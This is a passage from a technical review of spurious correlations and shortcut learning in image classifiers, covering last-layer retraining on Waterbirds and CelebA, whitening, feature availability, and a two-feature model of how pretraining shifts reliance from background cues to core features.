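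UrbanCars allows a more direct test. *Inference Dynamics* replaces the background of each image with one of the opposite type while keeping the same car and second object in the same positions. The change in $m(x)$ measures the effect of the background regardless of where the boundary is. Running this test on the four LAION-2B models could show whether ViT-H/14 is more sensitive to backgrounds than ViT-L/14 or just has its boundary in a worse place.

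## Whether the right feature is present and whether it is used

A badly placed boundary between two prompts can make a model misclassify images even though its embeddings contain enough information to classify them correctly. A trained classifier can fail in a similar way. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the rest of the network extracts. That sum can be wrong because no feature describes the bird well, or because it gives too much weight to features that describe the background. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is low in both cases, but a larger model might fix only one of these problems.

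### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two problems by removing the backgrounds from test images. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against a plain grey background.

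| Training images | WGA, ordinary test images | WGA, birds on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any counterexamples had a WGA of only 38.4% on ordinary images, but it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It therefore had the bird features, but the background overrode them in ordinary images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong enough background can outweigh a clearly visible bird.

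The last row shows that a low WGA doesn't necessarily mean a network learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds. The network trained only on grey backgrounds can't have learned this from Waterbirds, yet it did hardly better on ordinary images than the network trained on the 95% correlation. Either it learned the association from ImageNet, or unfamiliar backgrounds of any kind lower its accuracy.

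These networks may have learned their bird features in pretraining, so the researchers also trained small networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture that determines the label. When the digit always matched the label, WGA was 0%. A new classifier fitted to the same networks' features could still identify the harder picture when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label only 99% of the time, the features were good for all three kinds of picture. In these experiments, training failed to produce the core feature only when the digit matched the label perfectly and was much simpler than the picture.

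### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining (DFR) uses the features a network already has and replaces only their weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. From held-out images with group labels, take the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background and more landbirds, so this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
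4. Compute the embedding $e(x)$ of each image and fit a logistic regression to the embeddings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights to get the new last layer.

With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the fit in step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top e(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, almost four times as many as there are images, so an unrestricted fit could match the labels by chance. The second term penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero. Because the images are balanced, the background no longer helps predict the label.

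In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the retrained layer relies less on a cue that usually predicts the correct label.

Izmailov and colleagues used the same procedure to measure the quality of a model's features. Refitting only the last layer of their ResNet-50 raised its score on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. With group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group, the model scored 90.7% before refitting and 89.9% after. Group DRO had therefore improved the weights on the features, but its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

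Last-layer retraining helps because the new images are balanced across groups, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. When the held-out images had the same group proportions as the training set, retraining was no better than ordinary training. This result counted against their initial suspicion that refitting on unseen images might help in itself. It fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' view that a bias in the fine-tuning data has to be corrected in the data. Because retraining depends on this balance, WGA after retraining measures what a linear layer can extract when given balanced examples, which an ordinary user may not have.

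### Why the last layer prefers the background

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* offers an explanation of why a last layer can neglect a readable core feature. On separable data, ordinary training approaches the smallest weights that classify every training image correctly. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the embeddings along direction $k$, and $v_k$ the classifier's reliance on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The quantity that training keeps small is then

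$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If the embeddings have a variance of 25 along the background direction and 1 along the bird direction, relying on the background incurs a twenty-fifth of the squared-weight penalty of relying equally on the bird. Whitening removes this advantage by giving all directions the same variance.

Whitening doesn't remove the spurious correlation, however. The paper's theorem covers a model in which the core and spurious features are equally noisy. If the spurious feature matches the label in, say, 90% of training examples and the noise is a tenth as large as the signal, the formula gives the core feature about 46 times as much influence as the spurious one after whitening. If the noise is as large as the signal, the ratio is only 1.7. A clean representation of the core feature therefore matters even when all directions have equal variance.

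### Seventy-eight models on two datasets

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with architectures from AlexNet to large vision transformers and several kinds of pretraining. On both datasets, WGA after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy, so models that were better at the task overall also had better core features.

WGA before retraining followed average accuracy less closely. On Waterbirds, many models had a WGA of about 20% whatever their average accuracy. Poor tuning may explain some of these results, since the researchers used the same settings for every model and acknowledge that they suited some vision transformers badly. On CelebA, WGA did not follow average accuracy among the best models, whose WGA was roughly 40% to 50%. The highest WGA, 51%, came from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. Its average accuracy was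 95.45%, compared with 96.2% for ConvNeXt-XLarge, a much larger network.

Retraining the last layer helped ConvNeXt-Large much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, it raised WGA from 88.9% to 97.2%, a gain of 8 points, compared with 22 for the ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-Large's original last layer was already making much better use of the bird than the ResNet-50's. On CelebA, ConvNeXt-Large reached 92.2% after retraining. No model exceeded 51% before retraining, so the gain was at least 41 points. Better models had better features for hair colour, but ordinary training still didn't give those features enough weight.

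Before retraining, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, did almost as well on Waterbirds as Ghosal and colleagues' base vision transformer. This is further evidence that attention isn't the reason the larger pretrained models do well.

### Waterbirds species in ImageNet-22k

To find out where the features came from, Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the last layer of pretrained models that they had not fine-tuned. A ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k) reached 94.0% on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning its features on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer raised this only to 94.3%. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k, so the network had already learned from labelled examples to tell these birds apart.

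Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning, especially for models with large-scale pretraining. The overlap also limits what we can learn about scale from the gains on Waterbirds. A model pretrained on ImageNet-21k may do well there because its pretraining included most of the task, and a similar model might not have that advantage on a task with unfamiliar objects. Hill and colleagues add that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, so a difference of a point or two between high scores may mean little.

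A model can do fairly well without the overlap. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, which has far fewer classes, reached 88.2% without fine-tuning and 92.9% with it. On CelebA, the best result was 88.3% with features never trained on its faces and 92.2% with features that were.

Pretraining alone helped much less on the text dataset MultiNLI. With last-layer retraining but no fine-tuning, two sizes of BERT had a WGA of 34% and 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Both exceeded 73% when the whole network was fine-tuned before last-layer retraining.

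### Satellite images and chest X-rays

Izmailov and colleagues also tested networks on images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. In the satellite dataset, the task is to recognise 62 kinds of buildings and land use, and the groups are regions of the world. In the X-ray dataset, the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain as treatment, so a network can learn to look for the drain.

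| Dataset | Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | WGA | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| CelebA | WGA | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 31.4% | 41.6% |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC on the harder group of patients | 68.8% | 71.6% |

A new last layer helps much less here, probably because the features are the main limitation. On both datasets, fine-tuning on the task's own images improved the features of every model tested. Better pretraining also helped. In the worst satellite region, a ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on ImageNet-22k classified 50.6% of images correctly, compared with 41.6% for the ResNet-50, but it still got almost half of them wrong.

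The comparison with Waterbirds is also inexact because the datasets differ. In the satellite images, the region doesn't suggest a wrong label as a misleading background does, and accuracy is low in some regions partly because they have few training images. The held-out satellite images also come from the same later years as the test images, so part of the 10-point gain comes from adapting to newer images. The X-ray dataset has no known healthy patients with a chest drain, so Izmailov and colleagues couldn't build a balanced set. They refitted the layer on all the validation images instead, which is a weaker correction.

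### Can the background still be read?

A representation can improve by describing the core feature better, by dropping the spurious one, or both. To measure the spurious feature, Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to predict the background instead of the bird. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was about 91% for the background, almost the same as for the bird after retraining. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict from the representation. On CelebA, fine-tuning made gender harder to predict in many models.

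Their results for text models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is negation, allow a comparison of model sizes. DeBERTa is newer than BERT.

| Model | WGA before retraining | WGA after retraining | Worst-group accuracy at detecting negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT base | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT large | 70.6% | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| DeBERTa base | 80.4% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
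| DeBERTa large | 81.2% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

In each family, negation is harder to read from the larger model. But it is about as easy to read from DeBERTa base as from BERT large, and DeBERTa base has a worst-group accuracy almost 10 points higher before retraining, so a model can rely less on spurious information without losing it.

### Separating the bird from its background

Deleting the background from an embedding would be easy if the bird and the background occupied different parts of it. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, using three frozen encoders: a ResNet-50, a RegNetY (a larger convolutional network) and a base-size DINOv2. They measured how strongly each number in the embedding responded to pixels on the bird and to pixels around the bird. They then kept only the numbers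 that responded most to the bird and fitted an ordinary linear classifier to the biased training set.

Keeping only 100 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers raised its WGA from 60.2% to 67.7%. RegNetY also improved, but DINOv2, the strongest of the three encoders, got worse, probably because each of its numbers mixes information about the bird and the background.

Next, they trained a linear map to split the embedding into one part that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and one that holds the remaining information needed to reconstruct the embedding. They trained the map on group-balanced data and penalised statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. A classifier that used only the bird part of the ResNet-50 embedding had a WGA of 78.7%, and keeping just the 20 directions with the most variance raised this to 81.7%. Using the bird part also improved results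 for DINOv2. These encoders therefore contain both bird and background information, which a linear map can largely separate, but finding that map required group labels.

Darbinyan and colleagues estimated that a linear classifier on the original ResNet-50 features could reach at most 82.9% worst-group accuracy (WGA). This ceiling is too low, since Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% from a ResNet-50 that also had only ImageNet pretraining. Darbinyan and colleagues fitted their classifier without a penalty on its weights, on test images that include 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, and both choices could have reduced WGA.

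The bird and background are easier to separate in caption-trained encoders, where the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of a bird component and a background component. With last-layer retraining, Zaazou and Thomas got a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 91.3% for CLIP and 92.2% for SigLIP 2, about 30 and 25 points more than with ordinary probes. CLIP trails Rammohan and colleagues' base-size DINOv2 by about 22 points with ordinary probes, but by about 3 when both probes are trained on balanced data. CLIP represents the birds nearly as well as DINOv2, but an ordinary probe on CLIP uses the background much more than one on DINOv2. Encoder size doesn't seem to change how separate the bird and background components are, since Zaazou and Thomas's similarity scores were almost the same for the base and large versions of both CLIP and SigLIP 2.

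They also measured sensitivity to the background directly. They put the same birds on land and on water, computed the average embedding $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ for each set, and calculated

$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{land}}-\mu_{\text{water}}\|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{land}}+\sigma^2_{\text{water}}}}$$

This index was 30.4 for CLIP and rose to 38.5 when they fine-tuned CLIP on a version of Waterbirds without counterexamples. They then trained the encoder to give each bird the same embedding on any background, using the bird's average embedding over many random scenes as the target. This reduced the index to 2.2 and raised the WGA of an ordinary linear probe trained without counterexamples from 24.5% to 91.8%. It also made the encoder worse at recognising scenes, which matters for a model meant for general use.

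### Traces of the camera

Encoders also retain cues that people can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) fitted linear classifiers to 47 frozen encoders to predict how each photograph was taken and processed. To keep the classifiers from guessing the camera from the subject, the researchers masked 95% of each image, which left the encoders unable to recognise what it showed. The classifiers for every caption-trained encoder still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers. None of those for self-supervised encoders exceeded 30%.

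These traces also affect which images an encoder places close together. For a large CLIP model, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. Ramos and colleagues didn't mask the images in this test, so CLIP's figure may partly reflect differences in what people photograph with each type of camera.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) concluded that the sensitivity came from correlations in the pretraining data. Photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG compression setting and varied how often its images had that setting. When the settings were random, they could barely be read from the embeddings of a trained ResNet-50. As the correlation grew, the settings became easier to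 read and interfered more with recognising objects. Traces of resizing and of the camera's manufacturer also became easier to read, although neither had been linked to the classes.

In a similar experiment with captions, Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images, in which camera settings correlated weakly, normally or strongly with the topic of the caption. Stronger correlations made the settings interfere more with recognition, but did not make them clearly easier to read from the models.

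Larger pretraining sets don't necessarily reduce these traces. Compression settings correlate slightly more with the classes in ImageNet-21k than in ImageNet-1k, and models pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about compression and cameras. The training methods also differed a little, so the dataset may not explain the whole difference. Still, pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which greatly improved WGA on Waterbirds, seems to have made models more sensitive to a cue that Waterbirds doesn't test.

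Image augmentation had a clearer effect. Training a ResNet-50 with the random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion used for DINOv2 greatly reduced its sensitivity to both processing and camera traces. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet Sketch, with the same network size and number of training images.

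## When pretraining makes the core feature the easy one

Gradient-based training favours features that are easy to extract, but how easy a feature is to extract depends on the classifier's input. A blue background is far easier to detect in raw pixels than the shape of a bill, but the bill may be easier to detect in the embedding of an encoder that has already learned to tell bird species apart. A larger pretrained model could therefore rely less on the background even if the task's data and the training procedure stay the same.

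*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features all predict the label, a network mainly strengthens the one that was easiest to decode before training, sometimes even when a harder feature predicts the label better. Pretraining changes which features are easy to decode at the start, but it has its own biases. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), small networks learned both an easy and a hard feature, but classifiers fitted on top of them still relied mostly on the easy one when both were highly predictive.

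Language models show a similar pattern. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied new relations derived from ones in the pretraining data of 11 models. A relation links subjects to answers, such as countries to their capitals. Fine-tuned models generalised better on a new relation if a linear probe could read the answers to the original one before fine-tuning. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original answers and for three other properties. When the fine-tuned models were wrong, their answers tended to match the probe's.

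### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature predicts the right label. Availability is how easily the network can extract it. To vary them independently, they generated data from two noisy numbers, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more accurate. They embedded both in a 100-dimensional input and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor than the core feature.

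When two noisy features both carry information, even the statistically optimal classifier uses both, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. Networks favoured the more available feature when the two were equally predictive, and a large enough difference in availability made them favour the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the other feature and right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. None of these networks was pretrained, so this result doesn't contradict Pham and colleagues' finding that deeper pretrained ResNets did better on Waterbirds.

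The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle whose colour was the shortcut and a square whose colour was the core feature, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle when the circle was larger. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with a misleading background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour or patches of it raised accuracy on those images. ImageNet-pretrained networks showed the effect too, so ordinary ImageNet pretraining doesn't remove the background's advantage.

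They also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If feature $i$ has scale $a_i$ and its average signal is $\mu_i$, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $a_i^2\mu_i^2$. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's scale is 24% larger. The result depends on several approximations and is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

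### A model with two features

In a toy model of what pretraining could change, every image has a label $y = \pm 1$ and two features. The core feature is $ay$, so it is always right. The spurious feature is $by$ in 95% of images and $-by$ in the other 5%. Pretraining sets the scales $a$ and $b$, which represent how available each feature is.

Logistic regression starts with both weights at zero. Its first gradient step moves each weight in proportion to half the average product of the feature and the label. That is $0.5a$ for the core feature and $0.5 \times (0.95 - 0.05)\,b = 0.45b$ for the spurious one. On a minority image, where the features disagree, the score for the right label is therefore proportional to

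$$0.5a^2 - 0.45b^2$$

After very long training, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin separator. If the training data include counterexamples, this consists of the smallest weights with $aw_c + bw_s \ge 1$ and $aw_c - bw_s \ge 1$. They are $w_c = 1/a$ and $w_s = 0$, so the spurious feature drops out. Without counterexamples only the first inequality applies. The weights are then proportional to $a$ and $b$, and a minority image scores

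$$\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

The table gives the score of a minority image for three pairs of scales. A negative score is an error.

| Effect of pretraining | $a$ | $b$ | After one step | Max-margin, no counterexamples | Max-margin, with counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 | −1.3 | −0.60 | 1 |
| Raises the core feature | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Raises both | 3 | 4 | −2.7 | −0.28 | 1 |

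Only the ratio of the scales determines whether the model classifies the image correctly. A pretrained model that doubles both $a$ and $b$ makes the same errors with more confidence.

Training can take a long time to reach the last column. With small steps, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, a minority image's score first falls to about −1.1. It becomes positive only after roughly five times as much training as it took to reach that low.

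Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a matching result for very wide networks. If a share $\alpha$ of the images are in the majority groups, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, then the network learns the spurious feature first when

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, $\beta^s = b^2$ and $\beta^c = a^2$, this is the condition for a negative score after one step. If it holds, then for a period at the start of training the expected loss on every minority image is higher than that of a random guess.

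### Starting weights and scales

In Theorem 4.1 of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, pretraining changes only the starting weights and has no lasting effect on in-support images. This doesn't conflict with the result here, where the starting weights are always zero and pretraining changes the features. The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum, which means that the core feature must sometimes be wrong. In that setting, making the core feature larger doesn't help, because tripling $a$ just divides the best weight on that feature by three and leaves the predictions at the minimum the same. Pretraining can still help by making the core feature more accurate.

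This probably explains why Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models. Their two features were noisy, so a linear classifier could reach a minimum of the loss where its weights compensate for differences in scale. In a linear model, scale matters when training stops early, when a penalty keeps the weights small, or when there are no counterexamples. The last case is an out-of-support shift, where Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect pretraining to help.

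The two-feature model leaves out much of what makes spurious features hard to remove. Its images have no individual details, so a network can't memorise the exceptions. Its max-margin solution also gives every image the same margin. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyses a linear task where the max-margin solution gives unequal margins, and proves that this solution depends more on the shortcut than on a core feature that is always right. Classifiers with uniform margins on the same task use only the core feature.

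Variation within each group matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied a linear network trained with squared error on clusters of images. If the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the images and waterbirds on land 2.5%. With a variance of 0.01, the weight for the common group is 1.4 times that for the rare one. With a variance of 1, it is 13 times as large. Because this happens without any drive towards large margins, Lim and colleagues conclude that such a drive can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

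Full fine-tuning also changes the scales during training. Anguita and colleagues proved that their two-layer network faces a trade-off between reusing pretrained features and finding a solution with few features. They also pretrained a ResNet on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned it on two other classes. Changing the size of the initial weights in different layers affected its accuracy, so the benefit of pretraining depends partly on settings unrelated to the data.

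### Does pretraining separate the values of the core feature?

Nothing in the two-feature model implies that more pretraining raises $a$ faster than $b$. One way to achieve this is to pretrain on labels that name the core feature. Lim and colleagues tested this with photographs of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. They measured the availability of a set of labels $g$ as

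$$A = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

where each entry of $K$ describes how much a training step on one image changes the output for another, and $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of $K$. Labels with a high $A$ are quick to learn. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, a shortcut label based partly on colour was more available than the true label, and the network's predictions followed it. For an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, the true label was more available throughout training, and the predictions followed that instead. ImageNet includes both cats and dogs.

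It also has dozens of bird classes, yet the result on Waterbirds was much less favourable. Lim and colleagues compared the true label with a shortcut label that counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is on water. The pretrained network's predictions agreed with the shortcut label on about 83% of test images and with the true label on about 82%. The shortcut label was also slightly more available on average, but with the usual loss this difference was smaller than its variation between runs. Bird classes in general may be too coarse a match for Waterbirds, since Ghosal and colleagues' models benefited far more from ImageNet-21k, which includes many of the actual Waterbirds species.

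Labels aren't essential, though, since the largest DINOv2 did well on Waterbirds after pretraining without them. Performance seems to depend on how strongly the embedding varies with the kind of bird, and labels are one way to increase that variation.

The benefit is also less consistent on images unlike those used in pretraining. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), networks trained from scratch on ordinary photographs lost more accuracy than fine-tuned pretrained networks when colour or texture was suppressed. On medical images, pretraining made networks rely more on shape for blood cells but more on texture for tissue slides.

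### Do the two features vary independently in pretraining?

Pretraining can also raise $b$, as in the last row of the two-feature table. The link between caption PMI and CLIP's accuracy suggests that web captions have this effect. More captions that pair polar bears with snow don't train a model to favour the bear over the snow.

Some theoretical work assumes that better pretraining separates core features from spurious ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), for example, defines its stronger model as one that represents the task more efficiently and partly disentangles the core feature from the group. The assumption is reasonable for a theory, but it isn't evidence that larger models have this property. Zaazou and Thomas found no such advantage for the larger versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2.

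A control experiment in the same study comes close to a direct test. Zaazou and Thomas pasted birds onto random backgrounds and trained CLIP and SigLIP 2 to label the birds. The labels in this extra training thus described the core feature, and the backgrounds varied independently of it. They then trained classifiers on biased data. They repeated the experiment with photographs of people, using classifiers that had to tell women from men and biased data that placed women in kitchens and men on construction sites. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA).

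| Task | Background matches the label | CLIP | CLIP, extra training | SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2, extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 95% | 61.6% | 82.7% | 67.4% | 88.3% |
| Birds | 100% | 24.5% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 76.8% |
| People | 95% | 23.4% | 73.8% | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| People | 100% | 5.3% | 64.6% | 9.3% | 63.5% |

The gains are large, and they appear even when the later training data contain no counterexamples. The encoders stayed the same size, so the gains come from the right kind of data. But the extra training used the same classes as the later task, and the bird images came from the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds. General pretraining is unlikely to match a task so closely.

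The order of training matters as well. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over each photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. They trained two networks from scratch and varied how often the texture matched the label. The networks correctly classified 30.5% of images with a conflicting texture when the match rate was 10%, which is chance, and 8.8% when it was 75%.

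This advantage almost disappeared when Park and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on images with a highly predictive texture. Accuracy on conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one pass through the data and to zero after 48. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, a small convolutional network kept much more of the benefit after one pass. Its accuracy was 63.3% if the texture had matched the digit 25% of the time in earlier training, and 12.5% if it had matched 75% of the time. Digits are easy to recognise, but the CIFAR-10 networks were poor at recognising objects to begin with, so their $a$ in the two-feature model was probably still small when fine-tuning began.

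### Counterexamples in the task's data

Park and colleagues also fitted linear probes to frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, and varied the texture's reliability only in the probe's training data. The table gives accuracy on images with a conflicting texture, averaged in each test over all the encoders, raw pixels and, for digits, two untrained networks.

| Texture matches the label | CIFAR-10 photographs | Handwritten digits |
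| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 38.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 0.5% |

Accuracy declines gradually while some counterexamples remain and collapses when there are none. The test has no setting between 75% and 100%, so it doesn't show what happens at the 95% used in Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas's results partly fill that gap. For CLIP without the extra training, a 5% share of counterexamples adds 37 points on birds but only 18 on people. Even a group-balanced probe on CLIP gets 66.8% on people, far less than on birds, so counterexamples seem to help less when the encoder represents the core feature poorly. That agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained language models learned from a few counterexamples more easily on one task than on another.

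How long the core feature takes to catch up also depends on how rare the counterexamples are. LaBonte and Muthukumar worked this out for a single idealised neuron. The spurious feature grows first and levels off, and the core feature then grows from a small starting size $s_0$ until it overtakes. If counterexamples make up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the time this takes is

$$\tau = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/s_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

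where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Their formula doesn't include pretraining, but a larger $s_0$ can stand in for it.

| Share of counterexamples | Time with $s_0 = 0.01$ | Time with $s_0 = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| 1% | 59.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.1% | 404 | 237 |

A tenfold head start cuts the time by a little over 40%, while reducing the counterexamples from 5% to 1% more than triples it. This may partly explain why scale helped more on Waterbirds than on CelebA, where counterexamples are much rarer. But the formula describes one neuron with simplified dynamics and can't predict how long a real network would need.

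In the two-feature model, a minority image gets the right label even without counterexamples in the training set if $a$ is larger than $b$. Rammohan and colleagues' cats-and-dogs experiment may be an example, since WGA rose with the size of DINOv2 although the training set had no counterexamples.

### Several misleading cues at once

Suppose the two-feature model has a second spurious feature with scale $c$, which also matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the first. After one step, an image in which both cues are misleading has a score proportional to

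$$0.5a^2 - 0.45b^2 - 0.45c^2$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = c = 2.5$, an image with one misleading cue scores 4.5, because the other cue cancels it. An image with two misleading cues scores −1.1 and gets the wrong label. This resembles the ResNet-50 on UrbanCars, which performed far better with one misleading cue than with two. The core feature can outweigh $k$ equally strong misleading cues only if its scale is at least about $0.95\sqrt{k}$ times theirs. Pretraining that raises $a$ enough for one cue may therefore still fail with two, which would fit Sarridis and colleagues' finding that model size was most weakly linked to accuracy when both cues conflicted.

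In the max-margin limit, images with one misleading cue are enough to bring both spurious weights to zero, even if no training image has two. The UrbanCars training set includes hundreds of images with one misleading cue, yet a ResNet-50 with ordinary training still has a low WGA, so real networks evidently don't reach this solution.

Waterbirds may have a second cue too, the class imbalance. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The network first labelled every image a landbird, which is right for about 78% of the training images, and only later began to follow the background. Both cues are misleading for a waterbird on land. The background label was less available than the true label throughout training, but the network's final predictions were closer to the background label. Measuring availability alone would therefore have missed the background's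 influence. Class balancing removes the advantage of always answering "landbird", which may partly explain why LaBonte and colleagues' larger models did better with balancing.
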